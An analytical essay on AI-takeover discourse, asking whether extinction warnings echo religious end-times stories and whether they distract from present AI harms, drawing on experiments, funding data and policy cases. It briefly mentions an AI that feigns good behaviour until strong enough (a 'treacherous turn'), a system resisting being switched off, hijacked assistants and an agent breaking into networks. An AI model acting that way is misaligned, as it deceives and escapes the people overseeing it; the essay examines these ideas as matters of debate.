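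People who responded to the letters could push the discussion further than either the authors or the editors. The best example is Yudkowsky's article in TIME, which reached the White House in one day. A reporter covering a call for a pause will naturally contact someone who thinks it goes too far and someone who thinks it doesn't go far enough, and the second person may supply the most extreme quotation in the article. Others made a separate argument, that the pause letter distracted from harms AI was already doing.

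Some larger claims go beyond the evidence. Horváthová concludes from a close reading of British articles that the media help to construct technological myths, and looks for the interests behind them. A close reading can show that an article is structured like a myth, but not whether that structure came from the journalist, the source or the reader. No one has shown that the letters made extinction a dominant theme, either. Existential risk was only a small part of AI coverage in the 27-country count, which covered the months when the pause letter and the 22-word statement appeared.

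## Is the fear of an AI takeover a religious end-times story?

Headline writers who call an essay about AI an "apocalypse warning" are borrowing a religious word. Geraci and Robinson (2019) explain in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that an apocalypse is, strictly speaking, a text, such as the Book of Revelation, in which God unveils hidden things, although most people now use the word for any end of the world. Several scholars of religion argue that predictions about AI also follow the plot of Jewish and Christian prophecies, and perhaps descend from them. That could help explain why so many people find the predictions gripping, but it is much less clear that it is a reason to disbelieve them.

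### What millenarians expect

Millenarianism is the belief that a coming upheaval will destroy the present order and open a transformed age. Some scholars use that word only for the catastrophic form and use "millennialism" for a more peaceful change, often to a thousand years of happiness. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) adopts this distinction and applies the catastrophic form to AI.

Mabel Barltrop and three followers started the Panacea Society, a small English end-times movement, in Bedford in 1919. They declared her the daughter of God and waited for Jesus to return. They believed that the Garden of Eden had been in Bedford and that they would live there for ever. The last member died in 2012. The society's money helped to set up a research centre on such movements. In April 2018 the centre held a conference on AI and the apocalypse in a marquee on the society's lawn.

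Unlike *The Terminator*, both forms of the belief end in a better world. In a book extract that ThePrint published, religious studies scholar Robert Geraci says Hollywood's "apocalyptic" films are really "eschatological", because they show the end of the old times without the start of new ones. The claim that AI could kill everyone doesn't, by itself, include a new world either.

### From Eden to the Mind Fire

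The broadest version of the religious thesis comes from the historian David Noble, who argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western enthusiasm for technology continues a religious tradition about a thousand years old. He found two early motives for it, the conviction that the apocalypse was near and the hope that knowledge would restore what humanity lost in Eden. Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* suggests that people wanted better tools anyway and gave Christian reasons for them because their neighbours might otherwise have suspected them of worldliness or magic. We would expect a lot of religious language under either explanation, so the two are hard to tell apart.

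Geraci (2008) argued in *Apocalyptic AI* that popular predictions about AI resemble early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. His main examples are the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that computers would improve exponentially until they far surpassed human minds. In their predictions, people would keep up by uploading their minds into machines, and intelligence would then spread through the universe in what Moravec called a "Mind Fire". The early apocalyptic writers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly one and expected purified bodies to live in. Geraci finds all three in popular robotics books, with evolution in the place of God.

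Moravec and Kurzweil's hopes for AI closely match a religious end-times story, down to the new bodies. They look forward to the rise of the machines and expect to join them. Geraci's evidence therefore bears more on the promises people make for AI than on the fear of losing control of it.

Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, studies how religious ideas reach people who may not be religious. In *Deus in Machina* (2026), a Farsight interview, she calls this process "epistemic osmosis". People who speculate about the far future get stuck and fall back on centuries-old ideas, mostly Western European and Protestant ones. Elon Musk talked in 2014 of summoning a demon. Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that torments everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it, looks very much like hell. Some Hindus connect AI with Kalki, the restorer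 they expect at the end of the present age.

Singler and Eiviler (2025), in *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, compare the camps in the AI debate to factions within a faith. "Doomers" expect catastrophe, while accelerationists want to build AI faster. They also quote the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction but mistakenly call it the "pause letter", which shows that even specialists can confuse two appeals with different aims.

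Singler describes her method as agnostic, meaning that she asks what people believe and leaves open whether it is true. Singler and Watts (2024) are less cautious in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*. They write that we can see AI as "a millenarian project", because its ultimate goal always seems to lie in the future. Their answer to whether AI will save or destroy us is "Probably neither". They may be right, but we can't forecast what a technology will do from the history of millenarian movements.

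### Did the believers create the danger?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to the movement they now criticise, do more than compare the fear of an AI takeover to a religious end-times story. They argue that a cluster of related beliefs is a central reason why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at almost any task.

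They call the cluster TESCREAL, from the initials of seven movements. Transhumanists want technology to give people longer lives and new abilities. Extropians, singularitarians and cosmists share that hope and also hope, in different combinations, for runaway machine intelligence and the settlement of space. Rationalists, who gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, try to improve their own reasoning. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

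In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres presents this as a religion for atheists, invented by some twentieth-century unbelievers who missed the hope religion used to give and imagined a heaven people could build themselves. AGI would be its god or, if the work went wrong, a demon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that the future could contain at least 10<sup>58</sup> digital people, so many that today's poor hardly count in comparison. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the academic version of the thesis, which traces the same ideals to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

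When the pause letter appeared, Torres accused its supporters of causing the problem. Torres says in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that longtermists hyped AGI as a "messianic thing", billionaires believed them, companies started building it, "and then suddenly they're freaking out". Some evidence supports this. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was an early investor in DeepMind and also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. Musk helped found OpenAI and then signed the letter. But Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits, and nobody can say how much later the race would have started without the believers.

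Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that Torres mistakes the assumptions behind a conversation for a creed that everyone in it must hold. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in voting and in the right to criticise rulers, but they are still separate parties. Brennan says it is not uncommon for effective altruists to accept the argument that AI is dangerous without accepting transhumanism.

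Even if Torres is right about the history, the danger could still be real. If rich companies are trying to build a god partly because their founders half believe in one, outsiders have more reason to worry about the result. Torres seems to agree in practice, since Brennan reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

### Six stages, one warning and one promise

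Thelot breaks the millenarian story into six stages and finds all of them in talk about AI. The scheme is specific enough to apply to individual people. Yudkowsky's TIME article, which predicted that everyone would die, can serve as an example of the warnings. Torres quotes an example of the promises from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to help with everything "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel".

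| Stage | What it means | Yudkowsky's warning | Andreessen's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | The present world is deeply flawed | Hardly, ordinary life is what he wants to save | Partly, people are sick and not clever enough |
| Prophecy | A prediction that calls on people to act | Yes, stop or everyone dies | Yes, building AI is "a moral obligation" |
| Tribulation | Trials that usually leave only the worthy | No, the AI spares nobody | No |
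| Existential risk | Humanity's survival is at stake | Yes | No, he thinks doom very unlikely |
| Intervention | A god, a breakthrough or new rules save humanity | A worldwide ban | AI does the saving |
| Utopia | A perfect new age | Not in the warning | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Andreessen each tell only part of the story. Yudkowsky warns of the danger, while Andreessen sees only the paradise, which makes him a millennialist of the peaceful kind, if he is one at all. Thelot gets all six stages by combining their accounts. The flawed human body and the age of abundance come from people who want to build superintelligence, and the extinction comes from people who want to stop them.

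Some of the stages are also very broad. Thelot counts a change in how people regulate a technology as an intervention, so any warning that comes with a policy proposal includes that stage.

The comparison is weakest on attitudes to the catastrophe. Thelot writes that in both the Christian story and the AI story, the catastrophe is "not only inevitable but necessary" for paradise to arrive. Yudkowsky thinks an AI catastrophe would be the end of everything and wants governments to prevent it, if necessary by bombing data centres. But when someone asked how many people could die to prevent AGI, he said that there should be enough survivors to keep the species going, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". That is closer to Revelation, since a remnant survives a disaster and goes up to the heavens.

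The pattern better fits people who warn about AI while building it. Religion News Service points out that what it calls "pro-AI doomsaying" is usually conditional, like religious prophecy: some of us will survive if we are faithful, or if we align AI with human values. Johnson (2026), in *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying*, sees this as faith in technology disguised as fear of it.

In *AI as Symptom and Dream*, the science writer Margaret Wertheim found would-be saviours in the pause letter too. By her account, hundreds of articles echoed its warning. She noted that after its warnings the letter ends by promising an "AI summer" in which everyone enjoys the benefits. She took the real message to be that we need saving from bad AI and that only the people behind the technology can save us. This reminded her of Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, written in the early seventeenth century, in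 which a priesthood of scientists called "the Fathers" looks after a grateful population.

Wertheim is right that the letter's first hundred signatories came overwhelmingly from elite universities and technology companies, and that they asked for money for their kind of research. But they also asked for new regulators and outside audits, which people who wanted to be the Fathers would hardly have done.

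### Does the likeness count against the warnings?

Thelot concludes from the similarities that policymakers should give the warnings less weight, and that the warnings are interesting mainly for the old, buried fears they reveal. In *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), Geraci also thinks the connection with religious prophecy makes godlike machines less likely, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true.

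If this is an argument about where the warnings come from, it commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. Noble's chapter on space exploration, "The Ascent of the Saints", provides a good counterexample. Rockets reached the Moon even if a longing for heaven drew engineers to rocketry.

A better version of the argument is that past predictions of the end of the world have failed, so the next one probably will too. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 such predictions, and every one whose date has passed was wrong. But *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an undergraduate's essay, points out that nobody could ever read a list that included a correct one. Survivors will always find a perfect record of failure, whether the risk they ran was large or small. Most of the predictions also come from religious traditions. Their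 failure is good evidence that scripture can't tell us the date of the end, but poor evidence about forecasts made by other means.

Geraci grants that Moravec and Kurzweil have more to go on than a religious vision, because anyone can measure progress in computing. His other objections are that exponential growth can't last and that software for suggesting email replies, which Kurzweil was then working on at Google, is a very long way from a transcendent mind. These are ordinary technical arguments that don't depend on the comparison with religion, and the one about emails is less convincing now than when he made it.

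The resemblance still helps show which forecasts deserve suspicion. Believers whose date for the end has passed have often calculated a new one. We should be equally wary of a forecaster who keeps changing the date for superintelligence without explaining why the last one was wrong. A forecast with a date can at least be proved wrong, so giving a date is not itself a fault.

Another bad sign is the belief that a chosen group must save the world. Torres quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who used to work with Yudkowsky, as saying that the world must be saved by "mathematicians, computer scientists, and philosophers", people much like his colleagues. It helps to ask who would gain power from the proposed remedy. A worldwide ban would give Yudkowsky no special authority, but someone who runs an AI company would gain power by persuading people that a careful company like his must build superintelligence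 before a careless one does.

The resemblance should also make us watch for claims that nothing could refute. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough not to need to. If good and bad behaviour both confirm the danger, no observation can count against it. The idea makes some sense, because a human fraudster would also behave well at first. But people who rely on it should say what would change their minds. For example, they could agree to be reassured if researchers examined a system's internal workings and found no sign of such a plan.

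### Nuclear weapons and climate change

Thelot's stages also fit dangers backed by physical evidence. Noble called his chapter on atomic weapons "Armageddon", and the other stages are easy to fill in. Hostile nations are the soiled state, the physicists are the prophets, radiation and famine are the tribulation, and disarmament leads to lasting peace. For climate change, the world is polluted, scientists warn of fires and floods, and clean energy brings a greener age. Both fit at least as well as Yudkowsky's warning does. Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities and the planet is getting warmer, so well-founded warnings can fit the pattern too. Finding it in a warning about AI therefore doesn't show that the warning is unfounded.

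*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* argues that AI predictions resemble those of evangelical Christians, while climate scientists make predictions that could be proved wrong, reason from known causes and expect no sudden break in history. One assessment examined 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000. All of them correctly projected warming, and 10 were consistent with the observed rate. AI researchers, by contrast, had disappointed their backers by 1973, and a Japanese project that cost 850 million dollars ended in 1992 having achieved little. The author therefore rejects the estimates of the philosopher Toby Ord, who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century and climate change about 0.1 per cent.

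These are good reasons to trust climate science, but they are all about evidence, and the comparison with evangelicals adds nothing to them. The author is 95 per cent sure that the religious parallel exists but unsure how much it should lower the credibility of the predictions, which is a fair position. The complaint about broken promises is also much weaker now that AI systems do many of the things earlier researchers promised.

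The essay is right that warnings about AI have less physical evidence behind them than warnings about nuclear war or climate change. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is nothing comparable to Hiroshima or a century of temperature records.

### How those who warn reply

Brennan is "all for religion" if working together for a better world makes a community religious, and points out that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. According to *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, Bostrom argues that transhumanists can't be a religious movement because many of them have scientific or philosophical expertise. His defence is weaker than Brennan's, because plenty of scientists have also been believers.

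Brennan's more important point is that the two sides disagree about facts. Whether you worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether you think AI might kill everyone within 30 years. You don't have to care about trillions of digital descendants to worry, because the people who would die include you and everyone you know. On this view, the way to settle the disagreement is to examine the argument.

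Many people who warn of an AI takeover don't expect a utopia, which weakens the comparison with religious end-times stories. Most of the pause letter signatories whom two MIT students interviewed didn't expect an apocalypse either. The comparison fits some of the best-known figures better, since Yudkowsky still hopes humanity will reach the stars, and the pause letter included the hope of an "AI summer".

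Some of the arguments are easier to test than others. The goal-conflict argument implies that a capable system with a fixed goal will try to avoid being switched off if it can, and researchers can set up that situation to see what happens. They can't test the extinction claim this way, because the only decisive result would be extinction itself, which would leave no one to record it. People who estimate the probability of extinction therefore have to rely partly on judgement, and a story they have known since childhood could influence that judgement without their noticing. This also applies to people who put the probability close to zero, since they grew up with stories in which the world is saved at the last minute.

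## Does talk of an AI takeover draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction argument is that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms, meaning the damage AI systems already do through discrimination, false information, surveillance or lost work. Most people who make this argument also find the warnings about existential risk far-fetched, but they don't have to. A person could think AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone and still object that nobody is checking the software courts use now.

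### What the critics want people to look at

The argument that talk of an AI takeover draws attention away from present harms is older than ChatGPT. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo addressed it to researchers and their funders in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016), just after helping to organise a series of workshops on AI for the White House. They complained that hypothetical situations had dominated public debate, above all the possibility that a highly intelligent system might end up ruling or destroying us. Meanwhile, doctors, judges, banks and employers were already using AI, and there was no agreed method for measuring its lasting effects on people.

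Crawford and Calo cite the Chicago police, who used an algorithm to predict who was most likely to be involved in a shooting. A 2016 study found that this made the police more likely to target certain people but did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to look into the history of the police data, ask residents about it, and find out whether the police used similar methods to identify officers likely to commit misconduct. They also cite an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that software judges used to estimate the risk of reoffending was almost twice as likely to flag black defendants by mistake as white ones.

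This complaint became a public quarrel after the pause letter. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They thought the letter ignored three harms already under way. Companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build their products. Synthetic media were spreading, reproducing prejudice and making it harder to know what to trust. And power was becoming concentrated among a few people. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to be accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists and migrants at automated borders, to have a say.

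Gebru and Bender's group went too far in writing that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms". Its requests included liability for harm, as well as watermarks, which the group acknowledged having proposed two years earlier. Still, a six-month halt to training bigger models would not have compensated artists or data labellers.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed comparison in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* pairs each of three dangers from the letter with a harm that already exists.

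| Subject | Danger they find in the letter | Harm they would rather discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Floods of deliberate propaganda | Careless reliance on AI, as when the news site CNET found errors in 41 of 77 articles drafted by an automated tool |
| Work | AI makes all jobs obsolete | Companies use artists' work without payment and pay people under two dollars an hour to filter toxic text |
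| Safety | Loss of control over civilisation | Users get chatbots to leak confidential details, and hackers could take over AI assistants |

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone should think about the long term, but they write that science fiction worries "have sucked up the oxygen and diverted resources" from pressing risks, including security. They give no figures for this. The two kinds of risk have also become harder to separate since 2023. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers is both the kind of security problem they wanted people to discuss and what people who fear a loss of control had warned about.

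Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, returned to the subject with Alex Hanna, the director of research at Gebru's institute, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They argue that corporate laboratories' talk of existential risk misdirects regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Part of their case depends on a low opinion of language models, which they compare to enormous Magic 8 Balls. That part is much less convincing now, but the evidence of wrongful arrests doesn't depend on it.

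The journal Nature made the same point in the headline of a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It also said that such talk suited technology companies.

These critics give good evidence that the harms exist, but very little that warnings about extinction cause people to neglect them. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Blake Richards and three other researchers, does describe how this could happen. People and institutions have finite attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so public debate can settle on a single subject. That sounds right, but it doesn't show which subjects would get less attention. Someone who spends an hour reading about extinction might otherwise have read about biased software, or about something unrelated to AI, such as climate change. The hour might also make them more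 interested in other AI issues.

### Four claims in one

People who make the distraction argument seldom say whose attention they mean. They could mean that of the public, editors, funders or legislators, and each version needs its own evidence.

| What might lose out | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People worry less about present harms after hearing about existential risk |
| News space | Coverage of present harms falls when coverage of existential risk rises |
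| Research money | Funders turn down work on present harms in order to pay for work on existential risk |
| Lawmaking | Legislators drop or delay measures against present harms to deal with hypothetical ones |

One of these could be true while the others are false. A government might neglect biased software because ministers are preoccupied with superintelligence, even though voters care much more about bias.

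### Three experiments on public concern

Public concern is the easiest of the four to test, because researchers can decide who reads what. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the University of Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, including the distraction argument, in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

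The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for studies, and balanced the samples by ideology and gender. Three groups each saw five headlines with a few lines of text. One group read only about existential threats, another only about present dangers and a third only about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in content but not in style.

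In Study 1, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how likely AI was to cause various problems or be capable of causing them, which Hoes and Gilardi call "capability". The researchers then realised that this question might mix up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2, in May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, in June, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions. Nobody took part in more than one study.

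The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3, on a scale from 1 to 5. But people in Study 3 still thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. An adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

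| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

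Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly larger than chance would explain. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about AI in general.

The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is awkward for Hoes and Gilardi because it only just misses the usual cutoff for statistical significance. It is also what the distraction argument predicts, since an unfair loan decision may look trivial next to the end of the world. Study 3 was larger and did not repeat the result, so chance is the likelier explanation, but Study 3 had no British participants and doesn't quite settle the matter. The impact question may also be a poor measure. People rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms and of AI's benefits, which is strange if they were picturing human extinction.

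The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the result. Hoes and Gilardi failed to find a consistent distraction effect, but they did not show that there is none. Each participant read five headlines once, whereas newspaper readers have seen such headlines for years. The experiments ran in the first half of 2024, before the petitions and incidents of 2026. Participants also read only text, without the pictures of metal skeletons that sometimes accompany it, so the experiments test the loss-of-control argument and the extinction claim more than the robot uprising shown in films.

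People could also stay worried about present harms but stop expecting anyone to act on them. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a recent restatement of the distraction argument, predicts this kind of paralysis, in which the public accepts present harms as necessary to avert an apocalypse. Ratings of likelihood and impact wouldn't detect it. Hoes and Gilardi came closer by asking some participants about signing a petition and supporting AI policies, but their paper concentrates on the three ratings.

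The experiments did impress Narayanan, one of the critics. When the paper came out, he wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He no longer believed that talk of an AI takeover distracts individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi had tested, or that it distracts the coalitions that try to influence policy.

### Space in the news

An experiment that assigns people headlines to read can't show what they would have read otherwise. If a newspaper prints a story about extinction instead of one about a wrongful arrest, its readers don't get the chance to worry about the arrest.

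But the amount of space for AI news isn't fixed. Coverage of AI grew so fast after ChatGPT's launch that stories about extinction could increase without displacing other AI stories. Existential risk also came up in only about 7 per cent of the reports of harm in the 27-country count. If editors had replaced all of those with articles about present harms, the number of such articles would have risen by at most 8 per cent.

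That calculation gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 12. It also averages over almost three years, so the extinction stories could have crowded out others for a few weeks in the spring of 2023 without changing the total much. A better test would compare coverage of discrimination or surveillance just before and just after the pause letter.

Over a longer period, reporting on present harms has grown. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites an OECD analysis of media reports that found increasing coverage of synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and fraud, and disruption to jobs. The increase may partly reflect more incidents, so it doesn't show that editors' priorities stayed the same. But it makes it hard to argue that the press has lost interest in present harms.

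Google searches are another rough measure of attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites data that Grunewald collected in 2023, in which interest in AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady after that spring's warnings. People searched more for "algorithmic bias" and for several of the researchers who had complained of being drowned out. Copyright was a possible exception. Searches for it also rose, but after adjusting for general interest in AI, more interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in copyright. The calculation assumes that no other event affected both subjects, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news.

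### Who gets the money?

The complaint about money is easier to sympathise with. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decisions, writes in a position paper that longtermist ideas about AI "receive outsized resources". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute alone has received more than $600 million, and argues that so much interest ought to rest on a stronger case.

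Funders on both sides have published plans for 2026. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for people looking for grants, Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate 100 million dollars in the year, and SFF plans to give between 20 and 40 million. The largest funder, an organisation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz mainly finance, made 184 grants in 2025 from its fund for work on advanced AI, according to the same guide.

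On the other side, ten American foundations have formed Humanity AI, a five-year, 500-million-dollar programme whose subjects include labour, democracy, education, security and the arts. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes it as a way to give people a stake in the future of AI. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) puts the first grants from the shared fund at 8 million dollars, with another 10 million to follow through an open call. According to Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026), nine organisations received 500,000 dollars each, including the AI Now Institute and DAIR, where Gebru and Hanna work. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* also lists TechEquity, which campaigns to hold the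 technology industry accountable for its economic effects, and Student Defense, which will write guidance for universities on using AI.

The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* records support for 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries. Their work includes lawsuits and campaigns against harms to marginalised communities.

Spread evenly over five years, Humanity AI's money comes to 100 million dollars a year, about what Macroscopic Ventures alone plans to donate. The lists leave out too many funders to give a total for either side. Philanthropists concerned about catastrophe probably spend considerably more, though, which supports AlgorithmWatch's use of the word "outsized".

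The money that Tuna and Moskovitz's organisation spends on AI safety didn't necessarily come from work on present harms. The organisation supports about a dozen causes, and without AI safety, the money might have gone to any of the others. The best evidence of diversion would be a foundation that used to pay for research on discrimination and then switched to superintelligence. The Ford Foundation, one of the main supporters of work on present harms, didn't make that switch. In 2021 it gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, 570,000 dollars over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the statement on extinction, it gave the group 1.33 million dollars over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford also increased its annual support for DAIR. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would put more than 200 million dollars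 into AI's current harms, and the warnings about extinction may have helped to persuade them.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025. Papers on AI safety rose from about 600 a year to more than 2,000, or from 9 to about 12 per cent of all papers. The most common safety subjects were false information and discrimination, both of which the critics want people to study, so the main conferences have clearly not abandoned present harms. Misuse by malicious people came third. The study had no separate category for loss of control, so we can't tell from its figures how that subject compares.

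Chalkidis and Søgaard did find a neglected subject: only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with what AI does to people's thinking and mental health. Two of those were about addiction, and none were about deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop using. They suggest five reasons. Companies work first on harms that the law already covers and on those that would put customers off. A slow loss of skill is harder to detect than a racist sentence. Researchers prefer problems on which they can publish quickly, and academics tend to follow the industry's lead. Chalkidis and Søgaard admit that this list reflects their own impressions. But fear of extinction isn't on it, so a present harm can go unstudied for reasons unrelated to takeover stories.

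### Summits, bills and vetoes

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, believe that governments were distracted from present harms. Most of the group worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI. They describe a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers had documented and the subjects of two international initiatives of 2023, Britain's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process. In their view, both gave priority to speculative catastrophes and a narrow, technical idea of safety.

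Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers to show what the initiatives had missed, and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories, at the level of individuals, society and the natural world. A substantial number of the papers were about bias and discrimination. The review is a useful guide to what researchers worry about, but the team did not code the governments' agendas in the same way, so readers have to take its description of those agendas largely on trust.

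The description is fair for the British summit, which is the clearest case of an official agenda that put catastrophe first. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The government explained beforehand that it did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which it thought other international bodies and each country's own laws could handle better. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable and compare it to a climate summit that spends little time on habitat loss. The comparison works only if somebody else is dealing with the other subjects.

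Swoboda and colleagues, who are mostly philosophers, give the most systematic analysis of the argument. They break it into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms if it happened.

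They find the argument largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains that growth more simply than talk of extinction does. They also think money for AI could pay for work on present harms. They go too far when they claim there is no evidence of a causal link, since Tallinn and Musk, early backers of DeepMind and OpenAI, were both worried about superintelligence.

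Their main example on lawmaking is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. He argued that the bill might hold back innovation and that, by concentrating on the biggest models, it overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could prove just as disruptive. The second reason is close to the distraction argument, and Newsom used it to stop a law about catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* counts the legislature's passage of SB 1047 as a sign of how far existential risk has entered politics, though the veto shows that this influence has limits.

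The other example is President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 at the height of the debate about extinction. It also covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference, although introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its provisions on both bias and dangerous capabilities. We would not expect both to be revoked together if each side gained at the other's expense.

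This analysis deserves some caution. Risto Uuk, its second author, works for the Future of Life Institute. Many of the facts come from Grunewald's review, and the examples of legislation stop in 2024, so they don't cover lawmakers' reactions to the much louder warnings of 2026. The logic also has a gap, because a governor who signs some bills on deepfakes might have signed more if his staff had not spent months on SB 1047. To test this, someone would have to follow the calendars of legislative committees and ask which bills ran out of time, and why.

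Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. A regulator who worries about bias might spend a limited budget on removing prejudice and abuse from training data, which someone who worries about misaligned superintelligence might consider useless. Narayanan and Kapoor make the reverse objection to the pause letter, that a halt to new models does nothing about the ones already in use. People who want different measures will sometimes compete for the same regulator's resources, whatever the public thinks.

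### How much attention does a small chance deserve?

If talk of an AI takeover does draw some attention away from present harms, that is a mistake only if a takeover deserves the attention less. Huw Price, a philosopher who helped to found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, takes up this question in his reply to Nature's editorial. An early version appeared as *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), and he published the final version alone.

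*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) starts from a rule of risk management: the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price compares Nature's editors to the NASA officials who objected in 1986 when engineers advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in freezing weather. The shuttle exploded, killing all seven crew members. NASA's managers said they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while the agency's engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

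Price suggests using commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in every 10 million flights, as a benchmark for AI. He treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that could wipe out humanity. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 expected deaths. AI researchers' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe are far higher than 1 in 10 million, so Price thinks anyone who wants to set the subject aside needs to be extremely sure of being right. He doubts that a journal's editors could have had the expertise to be that sure.

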